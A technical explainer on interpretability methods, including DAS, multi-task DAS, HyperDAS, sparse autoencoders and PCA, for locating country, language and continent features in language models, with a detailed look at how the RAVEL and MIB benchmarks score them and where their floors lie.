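Multi-task DAS, which Huang and colleagues introduced together with RAVEL, adds training pairs in which the base prompt asks about something else. For a country feature the total loss is

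L = L_Cause + (L_continent + L_language + L_time zone + L_latitude + L_longitude) / 5

L_Cause is the loss that DAS already uses. Each other term is the cross-entropy, after the country swap, against the base city's own value for that attribute. For Paris and Tokyo, the direction (0.95, 0.32) now gives a high loss on "People in Paris speak", because the correct answer is still "French". The direction (0.8, 0.6) gives a low loss on both prompts.

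Because the formula averages over the other attributes, language counts only a fifth as much as country. A feature that also transfers the language every time, but leaves the other four attributes unchanged, will still have a fairly low loss. A tester who mainly wants to separate country from language could reasonably give the language term more weight.

Adding the same terms to binary masking gives multi-task binary masking. Huang and colleagues found that this method generally worked better without the penalty on mask size, because the extra terms already keep unnecessary coordinates out of the mask.

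The name DAS may refer to different methods in MIB and RAVEL. Mueller and colleagues train MIB's DAS to match the causal model, which specifies the correct answer both for prompts about the target attribute and for prompts about the other two attributes. If the training pairs include both kinds of prompt, as MIB's test pairs do, MIB's DAS is closer to RAVEL's multi-task DAS than to RAVEL's DAS.

### Learning where to intervene

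All of these methods need someone to choose the token. HyperDAS, by Sun and colleagues, learns that choice too, though the layer remains fixed. It uses a hypernetwork, a second neural network whose output configures another procedure, in this case the swap. For a base prompt such as "Vienna is in" and a source such as "I love Paris", it works as follows.

1. The hypernetwork, a transformer with eight blocks, takes in a description of the concept, such as "the country of a city". While processing it, the hypernetwork can also attend to the language model's activations on both prompts, at every layer. The output is a single vector that encodes the request.
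2. It scores every pairing of a base token with a source token, using the request vector and the two tokens' activations. There is also a score for leaving each base token alone. In this example the highest score should go to the last token of "Vienna" paired with "Paris".
3. It computes a vector v from the request and uses v to turn a learned set of starting directions into the directions for this concept.
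4. It swaps the part of the activation along those directions between the paired tokens.

The turn in step 3 is a Householder transformation, which reflects every direction in a mirror at right angles to v. Its matrix is H = I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv). In the two-dimensional drawing, if the starting direction is (1, 0), then v = (1, −3) reflects it to (0.8, 0.6), the country axis, and v = (2, −1) reflects it to (−0.6, 0.8), the language axis. Reflection keeps the directions at right angles to one another, so one network can handle many concepts without fitting a separate W for each.

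In high dimensions, one reflection is less flexible than this drawing suggests, because it leaves every direction at right angles to v unchanged. Sun and colleagues use 128 directions, so any two subspaces made by reflecting the same starting set share at least 126 dimensions. HyperDAS therefore swaps almost the same subspace whether it targets the country or the language. It has to separate the two using the few directions that differ and the choice of tokens. Sun and colleagues do find that the v's for one attribute cluster together and apart from those for other attributes, so the reflection appears to contribute to the separation.

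During training, the pairings in step 2 are soft, so a base token can receive a weighted mixture of several source tokens. At test time, HyperDAS keeps a pairing only if its score is the highest for both tokens. To prepare for this, the second half of training gradually adds a penalty on source tokens that pair strongly with several base tokens. Without the penalty, the network tended to copy the last token of the source entity into most of the base prompt. When the penalty was too strong, it blended many activations together. Both solutions did well with soft pairings but failed once the pairings had to be one to one.

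The question must also be hidden from the network. If the network had access to it, then when the prompt asks for the country but the request is for the latitude, it could get the answer right by not intervening. Sun and colleagues observed this shortcut, and they now hide the mention of the attribute and every token after it in the base prompt.

The tokens that HyperDAS chose bear on the assumption that the last token is the right place. On the source side it took the value from the entity's name at all three layers that Sun and colleagues studied closely. On the base side the choice changed with depth:

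- At layer 7 it was erratic, and often fell on the marker that opens the text or on the word after the name.
- At layer 15 it was consistently the entity's name.
- At layer 29 it was often punctuation in the JSON prompts, which nobody had known to store attributes.

I wouldn't conclude from the last of these that the model stores countries there, and the text of *HyperDAS* doesn't settle the question. By layer 29, few layers remain in which the city's own token can affect the answer, so the network may just have found a position where an intervention can still change it.

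For city names of three tokens, the network took the country from the last token of the source city in at least 95 per cent of cases, but mostly wrote it to the second-last token of the base city. Sun and colleagues point out that if a concept has a location, it should be read and set in the same place. They therefore trained a symmetric version, which has to treat the two prompts alike, and it usually selected the last token in both cities. It scored about as well on cities as the asymmetric version, which gives some support to the usual choice of the last token. But HyperDAS selected more than one token 53 per cent of the time, so a search limited to a single token probably misses something.

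### Non-linear featurizers

Every method so far except the autoencoder swaps along straight directions at right angles, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that HyperDAS can only succeed if the concept has that form. Arad and colleagues describe two extensions of DAS, both from one team in the 2025 competition, that go further. The first passes the features through a small neural network during training:

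h = GeLU(W_u x)

x̂ = tanh(W_d h)

In this formula, x is the features, W_u and W_d are learned matrices, GeLU is a smooth version of ReLU, and tanh maps every value into the range from −1 to 1. This function lets training combine features in ways that a rotation can't. The second extension keeps only the tanh step. Both extensions improved on DAS for all three city attributes, and the second, simpler one did about as well as the first.

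The team applied the extra network only during training. If the final swap uses the learned rotation alone, the gain comes from finding better straight directions and isn't evidence that country has a curved shape inside the model. Arad and colleagues also caution that very expressive featurizers can locate variables that the model doesn't have.

### Feature size and cost

Researchers must set the number of directions, k, before fitting. Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 for RLAP and both forms of DAS, and chose the value that did best on the tuning data. RLAP usually did best with 32 or 128 directions on attributes that a linear classifier could read well. DAS and multi-task DAS did best with 512 or 2,048 on most attributes, although multi-task DAS already scored well with a feature about 4 per cent the size of the activation. Across methods, a larger feature generally raised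 the Cause score and lowered the Iso score.

Mueller and colleagues set k, the number of directions in a feature, to an eighth of the residual stream's dimensions for all three city attributes, which is 512 in Llama-3.1 8B. That is generous for continent, because six continents can be represented as equidistant points in five dimensions, whereas RAVEL's 158 countries would need 157. The spare directions can hold other information. A feature of 2,048 directions takes up half the activation, so it locates a concept only in a weak sense.

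The methods also differ in what they need and how long they take. Huang and colleagues fitted all of theirs on a single graphics processor, and report these times for all but PCA:

| Method | Labels needed | Fitting time |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | the attribute of each city, to select components | not reported |
| Sparse autoencoder | the attribute of each city, to select features | 100 seconds per pass through 100,000 activations |
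| RLAP | the attribute of each city | 1 hour per 100 iterations, with 128 directions |
| Binary masking | the correct answer after each swap | 35 seconds per 1,000 pairs |
| DAS and multi-task DAS | the correct answer after each swap | 50 seconds per 1,000 pairs, with 128 directions |

The autoencoder trains quickly because its training doesn't involve the language model, though the time given for it excludes collecting the activations. One autoencoder also works for all six city attributes, whereas DAS needs a new fit for each.

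HyperDAS takes about 2.4 times as much computation as multi-task DAS for one pass through the country data. Which method uses less memory depends on how many attributes are fitted at once. The language model takes 16 GB, to which HyperDAS adds 52 GB regardless of the number of attributes, while multi-task DAS adds 4.1 GB per attribute. For all 23 attributes that Sun and colleagues used, the totals are 68 GB for HyperDAS and 110 GB for multi-task DAS. For country and language alone, multi-task DAS needs about 24 GB, and fitting the two attributes one after the other would reduce that further.

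Searching over locations multiplies the compute needed. Covering two tokens, 32 layers and three attributes in Llama-3.1 8B means fitting DAS 192 times. Mueller and colleagues train each fit on about 30,000 pairs, which would take 25 minutes at the speed in the table, or 80 hours for the whole search. This is a rough estimate, because their model, hardware and feature size differ from those in the table. They didn't search exhaustively over the other training settings, and expect better ones would improve the results. HyperDAS removes the search over tokens but not over layers, so Sun and colleagues had to run it separately at 16 layers.

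## Computing the score and finding its floor

After fitting a feature, a tester runs the swaps on the test pairs and counts the right answers. Counting them is easier than finding the floor, which is the share an intervention would get right without having located anything. On both RAVEL and MIB the floor is about half, and some published scores are no higher.

### From answers to scores

RAVEL scores one feature at a time. If T is the attribute that the feature should hold, such as country, Huang and colleagues define three scores:

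Cause = the share of swaps on prompts about T after which the model gives the source entity's value of T

Iso = the share of swaps on prompts about another attribute after which the model still gives the base entity's value, computed for each other attribute and then averaged

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

They average Disentangle over the attributes of each entity type, and then over the five entity types, to get a method's overall RAVEL score.

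Mueller and colleagues use a single score for this task in MIB:

Interchange intervention accuracy = (swaps after which the language model and the causal model give the same answer) / (all swaps)

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* points out that this formula uses only the causal model's predicted answer. Two causal models that predict the same answers would therefore give a feature the same score, even if their inner workings were quite different.

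Here are eight invented swaps that test a country feature on Paris and Tokyo, with two wordings of the country prompt.

| Base | Source | Prompt asks for | Right answer after the swap | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Tokyo | country (sentence) | Japan | Japan |
| Paris | Tokyo | country (JSON) | Japan | Japan |
| Tokyo | Paris | country (sentence) | France | France |
| Tokyo | Paris | country (JSON) | France | Japan |
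| Paris | Tokyo | language | French | Japanese |
| Tokyo | Paris | language | Japanese | French |
| Paris | Tokyo | continent | Europe | Europe |
| Tokyo | Paris | continent | Asia | Asia |

- Cause is 3/4 = 0.75, because three of the four country prompts ended in the source city's country.
- Iso is (0/2 + 2/2) / 2 = 0.5, because the language never stayed the same and the continent always did.
- Disentangle is (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625.
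- Interchange intervention accuracy is 5/8 = 0.625.

The last two numbers agree because half the prompts ask about the country and the rest are split evenly between the other two attributes. MIB also uses half its base prompts for the target attribute, so its accuracy is close to a Disentangle score. On a test with equal numbers of the three kinds of prompt, the same feature would score (0.75 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.583.

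Scores from the two benchmarks are still not comparable, because RAVEL averages Iso over five other city attributes and MIB over two. Suppose a country feature is perfect except that it always transfers the language too, and base and source never share a language. In RAVEL its Iso is 4/5 and its Disentangle score is 90 out of 100, while in MIB it gets 75. A feature can therefore score 90 and still completely fail to separate country from language, so anyone who mainly cares about that separation needs to see the language part of Iso.

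### What useless interventions score

If the intervention in the invented table had changed nothing, Cause would be 0, Iso would be 1, and Disentangle would be 0.5. If it had replaced the whole city, Cause would be 1 and Iso would be 0, so Disentangle would again be 0.5. The feature in the table scores only 0.125 higher than that.

On real data, a method that does nothing scores slightly less than 50, because the model gets some prompts wrong even without a swap. Its Iso score is roughly the model's accuracy, and half of that is the floor, the score a method can get without locating anything. The floors below are calculated from the accuracies that Huang and colleagues report for Llama2-7B, not measured. The other two columns are their published Disentangle scores on unseen entities.

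| Entity type | Model accuracy | Doing nothing | Sparse autoencoder | Multi-task DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 97.1 | 48.6 | 52.8 | 73.4 |
| Nobel laureate | 94.3 | 47.2 | 48.2 | 60.8 |
| Verb | 95.1 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.5 |
| Physical object | 94.3 | 47.2 | 52.7 | 60.9 |
| Occupation | 96.4 | 48.2 | 41.1 | 56.0 |
| Average | 95.4 | 47.7 | 48.6 | 60.1 |

The autoencoder's average of 48.6 looks like half marks, but it is about what a tester would get by leaving the model alone. On unseen templates it scored 46.8, slightly below the floor. The average does cover some variation. The autoencoder was a few points above the floor on cities and physical objects and 7 points below it on occupations. (A method can do worse than nothing if its swaps damage answers that the model would otherwise get right, and an inexact reconstruction can do that by itself.)

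Multi-task DAS had the best average score of any method in RAVEL, 60.1, which is about 12 points above the floor and 40 below a perfect score. Its lead over the floor is largest on cities, at about 25 points, and smallest on verbs, at about 2.

These floors assume that doing nothing earns a Cause score of zero. That would be wrong if some pairs contained two entities with the same value of the target attribute, because the original answer would then count as a successful change. Huang and colleagues don't say in their definitions whether such pairs occur, but one of their results suggests that few do. A physical object's size has only four possible values (mm, cm, m and km), so at least a quarter of randomly drawn pairs would share a size. Binary masking found a size feature with an Iso score of 98.0 and a Cause score of 2.0. If a quarter of the pairs had shared a size, a feature that changes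 so little should have had a Cause score of about 25.

The same result shows that the floor can be a little higher for some attributes than for the whole entity type. The Iso score of 98.0 is above the model's average accuracy of 94.3 on physical objects, so the prompts involved must be easier than average. Doing nothing would score about 49 on these prompts.

*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, includes a version of RAVEL in which a trained mask selects the features to swap. This version also averages a Cause score and an isolation score, so the same arithmetic applies.

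Huang and colleagues did measure the other useless intervention, replacing the whole activation. It scored 40.5 on unseen entities and 39.5 on unseen templates, below the 50 that one might expect. If the swap took effect equally often for every attribute, and the model always answered with either the base's value or the source's, Cause and Iso would add up to 100, giving a score of 50. On unseen entities they add up to 81, so roughly a fifth of the answers probably matched neither entity. Ordinary errors account for perhaps 5 points of the gap. The rest may arise because the swap puts an activation from one sentence among the tokens of another, some of which still carry information about the original entity.

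Full replacement is therefore too low a baseline for Disentangle, because a method can beat it by 8 points and still do no better than leaving the model unchanged. PCA scored 39.5 on unseen entities and didn't beat full replacement.

### Trading Cause against Iso

A method that replaced the whole city on a random 30 per cent of prompts and did nothing on the others would score about 30 on Cause and about 70 on Iso, so Disentangle would again be 50. Any other percentage would give the same Disentangle score. A score near 50 can therefore come from a feature that does almost nothing, one that replaces almost everything, or anything in between.

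Four of the individual results behind RAVEL's averages, all on unseen entities, show how far apart these cases can be.

| Method and attribute | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, language of a city | 5.0 | 91.8 | 48.4 |
| Multi-task DAS, past tense of a verb | 1.2 | 88.4 | 44.8 |
| DAS, past tense of a verb | 92.0 | 11.9 | 52.0 |
| PCA, past tense of a verb | 95.3 | 4.6 | 50.0 |

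The autoencoder's language feature changed the language to the source city's in one case out of twenty. Its Iso score of 91.8 is high mostly because the swap did so little. Multi-task DAS changed the past tense even less often, and its Iso score is nearly 3 points below the floor for verbs.

By contrast, the DAS and PCA features for past tense changed the past tense almost every time, but they also changed the verb's definition, pronunciation and singular form. They had located the verb itself, and swapping the whole verb reliably changes the past tense because every verb has its own. None of these three methods isolated the past tense for unseen verbs, although their Disentangle scores, which range from 44.8 to 52.0, appear to rank them.

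Changing the feature size also moves a method along this line, because larger features generally raise the Cause score and lower the Iso score. If one method's feature is small and another's is large, the difference in their scores can therefore be due more to size than to method. Plotting Cause against Iso at several sizes avoids this problem, because the better method should have a higher Iso score at the same Cause score.

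Huang and colleagues chose the size automatically, by picking the settings with the highest Disentangle score on the tuning data. This is fair when some setting scores well above the floor, but otherwise the highest score may belong to the setting that has the least effect. That could be how the autoencoder ended up with a language feature that hardly ever changes the language. A tester could prevent this by requiring a minimum Cause score, say 50, before comparing averages.

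### The floor in MIB

Mueller and colleagues remove every example in which the model answers the base or source prompt wrongly. They report accuracies of 66.5 per cent for Llama-3.1 8B and 70.5 per cent for Gemma-2 2B on this task, so the filter matters. After filtering, doing nothing gives the right answer to every prompt about an attribute other than the target. It also gives the right answer to a prompt about the target if the two cities have the same value. Let s be the share of target prompts for which they do. Since half the prompts are about the target,

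accuracy from doing nothing = 1/2 + s/2

If no two cities share a value, the floor is 50. If 10 per cent of the pairs do, it is 55.

Similarly, if replacing the whole city takes full effect, its accuracy is 1/2 + t/2, where t is the share of the other prompts for which the two cities agree on the attribute in question.

The value of s depends on the attribute. If MIB draws its pairs at random from cities on six continents, at least one pair in six will share a continent, however the cities are distributed, so the floor for continent is at least 58. Country and language have many more possible values, so their floors are probably lower. A score of 60 would then be a modest success for country but at most two points above the floor for continent.

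MIB's published results allow a rough check. For full replacement, Mueller and colleagues report the average over layers and, in brackets, the best layer:

| Model | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

Their search includes the city's last token at the late layers, where a replacement can hardly affect the answer. The best layer should therefore score at least as high as doing nothing, which puts the floor for continent between the lower bound of 58 and about 62. For country, the floor is at most 57 in Gemma-2 2B and 53 in Llama-3.1 8B.

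The averages below 50 are consistent with the formula. At an early layer, the swap replaces only the last fragment of a city's name, so the resulting hybrid may have no recognisable country or language.

The score also depends on the source inputs. When the sources were Wikipedia sentences, full replacement for country in Gemma-2 2B scored around or below 50 at every layer. Accuracies were generally higher, for both full replacement and DAS, when the sources were prompts about a different attribute. Mueller and colleagues expect Wikipedia sentences to reduce accidental successes, in which the answer carried over from the source prompt happens to match the right one. MIB's averages combine both kinds of source.

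A test set can include pairs that match a city with itself. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, kept 40 cities and counted 1,600 possible swaps for each attribute. Since 1,600 is 40 × 40, the count apparently includes 40 swaps of a city with itself, which no exact method can get wrong. These are only 2.5 per cent of the total, and swaps between different cities on the same continent will have a much larger effect.

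One can find the exact floor of a new test by running the model once on the base prompts, without any swap, and scoring its answers against the labels for the swapped case. This doesn't require an estimate of s.

### Choices that move the score

In the MIB results for continent in Gemma-2 2B, full replacement scored 48 when averaged over layers and 62 at the best layer. This 14-point difference is larger than many differences between methods. Averaging penalises a method for layers where the model may not hold the concept, while taking the best layer favours methods that scored well at one layer by chance. MIB's leaderboard averages over layers, token positions and kinds of source input.

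It isn't always obvious which choice a published number reflects. Huang and colleagues write in their main text that they evaluated every layer and report the highest score on the test data, but their appendix lists one fixed layer for cities and another for the other entity types. The 40.5 for full replacement fits the appendix better. Replacing the entity's activation at the last layer should change almost nothing and score about 48, so 40.5 can't be the highest score over all 32 layers.

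**Matching answers.** *PLOT* (2026), which introduces another method for locating causal variables, defines interchange intervention accuracy in terms of "task-dependent output agreement". The tester has to decide what counts as agreement. MIB requires the same output tokens, so "the United States" might count as an error where the label is "United States". RAVEL accepts a latitude or longitude within two degrees, allows variants of a pronunciation, and relies on manual checks for open-ended answers such as the definition of a verb. A looser rule raises the score of a good feature, but it can also raise the floor, because two cities one degree of latitude apart count as having the same latitude.

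Another option is to compare a few candidate answers and ignore the model's other possible outputs. Mueller and colleagues used both methods to measure models' ordinary accuracy on a different task, choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Llama-3.1 8B scored 71 per cent when they took its most likely output and 100 per cent when they compared only the two names.

All of these rules reduce the model's output to right or wrong. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) instead measures how far a swap moves the log odds of the source's answer over the base's, which is the difference between the two answers' logits (their scores before the model converts them to probabilities). Suppose "France" starts 6 points ahead of "Japan". Under a right-or-wrong rule, a swap that cuts the lead to 0.1 fails and one that puts "Japan" 0.1 ahead succeeds, though the two features are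 almost equally effective. Accuracy also can't distinguish a swap that barely succeeds from one that overshoots. The paper uses replacement of the whole activation as its reference for how large an effect the model itself produces at that location, whereas for Disentangle the same replacement serves as a floor.

An accuracy of 57 per cent on MIB's 1,000 test pairs has a standard error of √(0.57 × 0.43 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, if the pairs are treated as independent. The usual 95 per cent interval is then about 3 points either way. If filtering removes a third of the pairs, the interval grows to nearly 4 points either way. Readers can compare two methods tested on the same pairs more precisely than this, but only if the tester also reports how often the two methods' results differ.

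Selecting the best layer on the test data adds to the problem. If 32 layers were equally good and their errors independent, the best would appear about 3 points better than it is. The errors are correlated because every layer is tested on the same pairs, so the inflation should be smaller.

DAS starts from random directions, so a second fit on the same data may also give a different score. Huang and colleagues report a single run on the test data for each method. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which uses further training to concentrate a behaviour in fewer of a model's components, reports interchange intervention accuracy in GPT-2 for three random seeds with 200 pairs each. It also includes controls with randomly chosen components and a task for which no such components are known. For an intermediate variable in the name-completion task, the accuracy was 0.930 after the extra training (0.910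 to 0.945 across seeds) and 0.645 in the unmodified model (0.640 to 0.650). The ranges are far apart, so the choice of seed is unlikely to explain the difference. For the output variable, both models scored 0.995. That test was too easy to distinguish them, which is a reason to check for a ceiling as well as a floor.

Anyone who tries many versions of a method on the same public test set will eventually find one that does well on those particular pairs. MIB therefore has public test sets for developing methods and private ones for the leaderboard. Its table of dataset sizes lists both a public and a private size for the other tasks but only one size, 1,000, for RAVEL, so a reader should check which set a published RAVEL score comes from.

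### Numbers to report with a score

A reader can judge a score for a country feature if the report gives:

- Cause and Iso separately, with the part of Iso that concerns language on its own line;
- the scores of doing nothing, replacing the whole activation and swapping a random subspace of the same size, all on the same pairs;
- the model's accuracy without a swap, and the rule for matching answers;
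- the number of pairs left after filtering, and how many of them share a country or a language;
- the size of the feature, and the scores at a few other sizes;
- the layer and token, the data used to choose them, and the average over layers;
- the number of fits, the range of their scores, and whether the test set was public or private.

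## How methods score on country, language and continent

DAS and its variants, which learn their directions from the results of swaps, score best on most of these tests. They do well on continent but much worse on country and language. Sparse autoencoders, which were meant to supply ready-made features for concepts like these, have mostly failed to beat the model's original coordinates. Researchers still disagree about how fair that comparison is.

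### Llama2-7B on unfamiliar cities

RAVEL gives the most detail, because it reports Cause and Iso separately for each attribute. Huang and colleagues swapped features at layer 16 of Llama2-7B, at the last token of the city's name. The table shows their results for cities that were not in the fitting data. Each cell gives the Cause score followed by the Iso score, both as percentages.

| Method | Country | Language | Continent |
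|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 58.6 / 36.3 | 33.3 / 34.2 | 45.2 / 32.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 70.0 / 40.4 | 5.0 / 91.8 | 15.2 / 82.5 |
| RLAP | 55.8 / 38.2 | 48.0 / 44.6 | 21.0 / 89.4 |
| Binary masking | 70.6 / 44.8 | 54.3 / 42.9 | 70.0 / 65.9 |
| DAS | 83.8 / 30.1 | 74.0 / 36.3 | 86.4 / 67.3 |
| Multi-task binary masking | 73.0 / 58.6 | 52.3 / 56.7 | 68.2 / 72.6 |
| Multi-task DAS | 65.6 / 82.7 | 51.7 / 86.4 | 69.2 / 92.1 |

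DAS changed the country to that of the source city 83.8 per cent of the time, more often than any other method. But after a country swap, about 70 per cent of answers about other attributes were wrong (an Iso score of 30.1), so the swap comes close to replacing the whole city.

Multi-task DAS, which also trains on prompts about the other attributes, raised Iso for country to 82.7. Cause fell to 65.6, so about a third of the country swaps failed, but the Disentangle score rose from 57.0 to 74.2. Language followed the same pattern, and its Disentangle score rose from 55.2 to 69.1.

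The extra training made less difference for continent, where Disentangle rose from 76.9 to 80.7. Plain DAS already left the other attributes unchanged about two thirds of the time. This makes sense because there are only six continents, and a feature can set the continent without encoding much else about the city. Some of the remaining side effects may come from the spelling of time zones, which changed 62 per cent of the time when DAS swapped the continent.

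Multi-task binary masking can't learn new directions, yet its Disentangle score for country was 65.8, almost 9 points above plain DAS. Training on the answers that should stay fixed evidently helped more here than being able to rotate the coordinates. For language, the two methods scored about the same, at 54.5 and 55.2.

Multi-task DAS's Iso score of 82.7 is an average over five attributes, so it can be high even if the method did not separate country from language. Llama2-7B answers 97.1 per cent of the city prompts correctly without a swap, so the average is 14.4 points lower than it could be. If language accounted for the whole loss, the country swap would spoil about 72 per cent of the answers about language. The true figure is probably lower, since the other attributes must account for some of the loss. But most of the other side effects were small, and country and language stayed entangled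 under all five supervised methods, while language and continent could be separated.

### Familiar cities in new wordings

As one would expect, the methods that learn directions from labels or swaps did better on country when the cities came from the fitting data, even with new templates. The Cause score for country rose from 83.8 to 89.3 with DAS, from 65.6 to 70.7 with multi-task DAS, and from 55.8 to 84.7 with RLAP. The Cause score for language, however, fell with every method.

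| Method | Language Cause, unseen cities | Language Cause, unseen templates |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 33.3 | 19.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| RLAP | 48.0 | 43.0 |
| Binary masking | 54.3 | 36.0 |
| DAS | 74.0 | 54.0 |
| Multi-task binary masking | 52.3 | 32.0 |
| Multi-task DAS | 51.7 | 20.0 |

Multi-task DAS lost the most points. Its Iso score for language was 90.3, so its Disentangle score was about 55, only a few points above what a method that does nothing would score.

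It isn't clear why the scores fell, but the small number of templates may be part of the reason. RAVEL keeps 90 city templates for Llama2-7B. If they divide evenly among the six attributes, there are 15 for language, and only about four of those are in the final test. One or two awkward wordings could then lower every method's score. That would explain why they all fell, but not why multi-task DAS fell so much further than RLAP. I would not rely on a language feature that had passed a test with so few wordings. A tester can easily check whether one or two templates are lowering the scores by reporting Cause for each template.

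RAVEL has a second country attribute, the country where a Nobel laureate was born. Multi-task DAS changed a laureate's country of birth 72.8 per cent of the time when only the wording was new, but only 28.0 per cent when the laureates were new. The Iso scores were similar, at 86.6 and 88.8. The dataset has only 600 laureates, and Huang and colleagues used half of them for fitting, so many countries of birth must have had very few examples. Finding a feature that works for cities is therefore weak evidence that the same method could locate "country" for other kinds of entity.

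Across all five entity types, multi-task DAS averaged 60.1 on unseen entities and 65.6 on unseen templates. Plain DAS averaged 56.5 and 57.3. RLAP, which trains on attribute labels but not on swaps, averaged 48.8 and 50.9. Huang and colleagues observe that scores rise with the amount of supervision. They connect the poor results of PCA and the autoencoder to Locatello and colleagues' earlier finding that disentangled representations are hard to learn without supervision.

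### Country and continent in GPT-2 small

RAVEL's autoencoder may have done badly only because its features were selected with a classifier. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger instead selected features by training a mask on the swaps, using four autoencoders that other groups had trained and published.

Of the four autoencoders, Joseph Bloom's is a standard one. OpenAI's is a top-k autoencoder, which keeps only the k most active features for each input. Apollo Research trained the other two end to end, which means training also penalises changes in the model's output when the rebuilt activation replaces the original. For one of these two, training adds a penalty on changes in later layers.

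Because GPT-2 small is a much weaker model than Llama2-7B, Chaudhary and Geiger made the test easier. They put five worked examples in each prompt, tested only country and continent, and kept only the 40 cities that had single-token names and whose country and continent the model knew. They also split the data by pairs rather than by cities, so they could fit every method on all 40 cities.

These are the results at layer 1, in per cent. The last column shows how many country prompts the model still answered correctly when the autoencoder rebuilt the activation with no swap.

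| Features | Country swap: country changed / continent kept | Continent swap: continent changed / country kept | Country prompts correct after rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons (original coordinates) | 96 / 46 | 48 / 97 | 100 |
| DAS | 94 / 93 | 94 / 99 | 100 |
| OpenAI autoencoder | 95 / 51 | 49 / 97 | 95 |
| Bloom autoencoder | 49 / 36 | 37 / 52 | 56 |
| Apollo, end to end | 84 / 24 | 24 / 81 | 67 |
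| Apollo, end to end with later layers | 86 / 33 | 32 / 82 | 1 |

DAS separated the two attributes almost perfectly, and it scored around 95 throughout the first seven layers. Its score fell after that, which Chaudhary and Geiger attribute to the information moving away from the city's token. Country and continent evidently can come apart inside a model, even though one entails the other. (The result needs some caution. A linear method has a lot of freedom when it only has to fit 40 cities, and the test included no new ones.)

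Only the OpenAI autoencoder matched the neurons. It averaged 73 on each swap, while the neurons averaged 71 and 72. At layer 5 it scored 70 on each, while the neurons scored 73 and 72. Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that autoencoder features are no better than neurons for this purpose, and that all four autoencoders score far below DAS.

However, the neuron scores may themselves be close to the floor. The country mask swapped 89 per cent of the coordinates, which nearly replaces the whole city, while the continent mask swapped only 12 per cent, which is almost no swap. Replacing everything preserves the continent only when both cities are on the same continent, and swapping nothing gives the correct new continent only for those same pairs. The two continent scores in the neuron row are 46 and 48. If a little under half the pairs share a continent, which is plausible for 40 well-known cities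 with short names, then neither the neurons nor the OpenAI autoencoder has separated anything.

It would still be true that autoencoders don't beat neurons, but only because both methods had failed, so the result would not be evidence that neurons are a good set of features.

The last column of the table shows that rebuilding the activation can by itself make the model fail, which no choice of features can correct. With the Bloom autoencoder at layer 1, this happened on 44 per cent of the country prompts. The damage varied by layer. At layer 10, the Bloom autoencoder preserved 23 per cent of the answers about country, while the OpenAI autoencoder preserved 97 per cent.

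One entry in the table looks wrong. When activations were rebuilt with the second Apollo autoencoder, the model answered only 1 per cent of the country prompts, yet 86 per cent of the country swaps succeeded. A swap with this autoencoder also needs a usable rebuilt activation, so the two figures are hard to reconcile, and I would not rely much on either.

### Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 in MIB

MIB ran the test on two larger and more recent models, both with published autoencoders. As in the GPT-2 study, a trained mask selects what to swap for every method except DAS and full replacement. Mueller and colleagues report the average score across layers, with the best layer's score in brackets.

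| Method | Gemma-2 2B: continent | Gemma-2 2B: country | Gemma-2 2B: language | Llama-3.1 8B: continent | Llama-3.1 8B: country | Llama-3.1 8B: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Mask on neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| Mask on PCA | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
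| Mask on autoencoder features | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Full replacement | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

DAS has the highest score in every column. At the best layer, it beats full replacement by more than 20 points on continent, by 10 or 11 on country and by 13 or 14 on language.

Mueller and colleagues read these results as evidence that a method can locate and disentangle the three attributes, with weaker evidence in Llama-3.1. That seems right for continent but generous for country and language. A country feature whose only fault was that it also changed the language would score at least 75 in MIB, but DAS's country features scored 67 and 64. They must also have failed to change the country in some cases, or changed the continent as well, and MIB's single score doesn't show which. The same reasoning applies to DAS's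 score of 70 for language. Some of the shortfall may also come from MIB's limited search over training settings.

Masks on autoencoder features did no better overall than masks on plain neurons. At the best layer, the autoencoder features were one point ahead for continent and language in Gemma-2 and behind by 2 to 9 points in the other four columns. Averaged over layers, they were behind in all six. A one-point lead is within sampling error with 1,000 test pairs or fewer, but the deficits of 7 to 9 points are larger than it would normally produce.

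The autoencoders do worse when compared with full replacement. For country in Gemma-2, the mask on autoencoder features scored 56 and full replacement scored 57. For language in Llama-3.1, both scored 57. The autoencoder features had a clear lead only on continent, by 10 points in both models. At best, they located something about the continent and very little about the country or the language.

Mueller and colleagues write that, across MIB's tasks, autoencoder features were the worst option apart from full replacement. On the city attributes, however, PCA usually scored lower. Masks on neurons did surprisingly well, particularly for country in Gemma-2, where they came within 2 points of DAS. In RAVEL, too, plain binary masking scored about the same as plain DAS on country. Country may be less spread out over the coordinates than the argument for rotating them suggests, or DAS may have more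 room for improvement on country than on language and continent.

### Regions instead of directions

Two developments since MIB's first results have challenged DAS on these attributes. The first came from the 2025 competition on MIB, where a single team entered the part on causal variables, using the two non-linear extensions of DAS described earlier. Arad and colleagues call the gains significant and attribute them to non-linear and low-dimensional projections. The part on circuits drew three teams with eight methods, so locating concepts has attracted less competition.

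HyperDAS, by Sun and colleagues, belongs to the same family but also learns which tokens to use. They ran it on Llama3-8B, which is neither RAVEL's original model nor one of MIB's, so its scores can't be ranked against those in the tables above.

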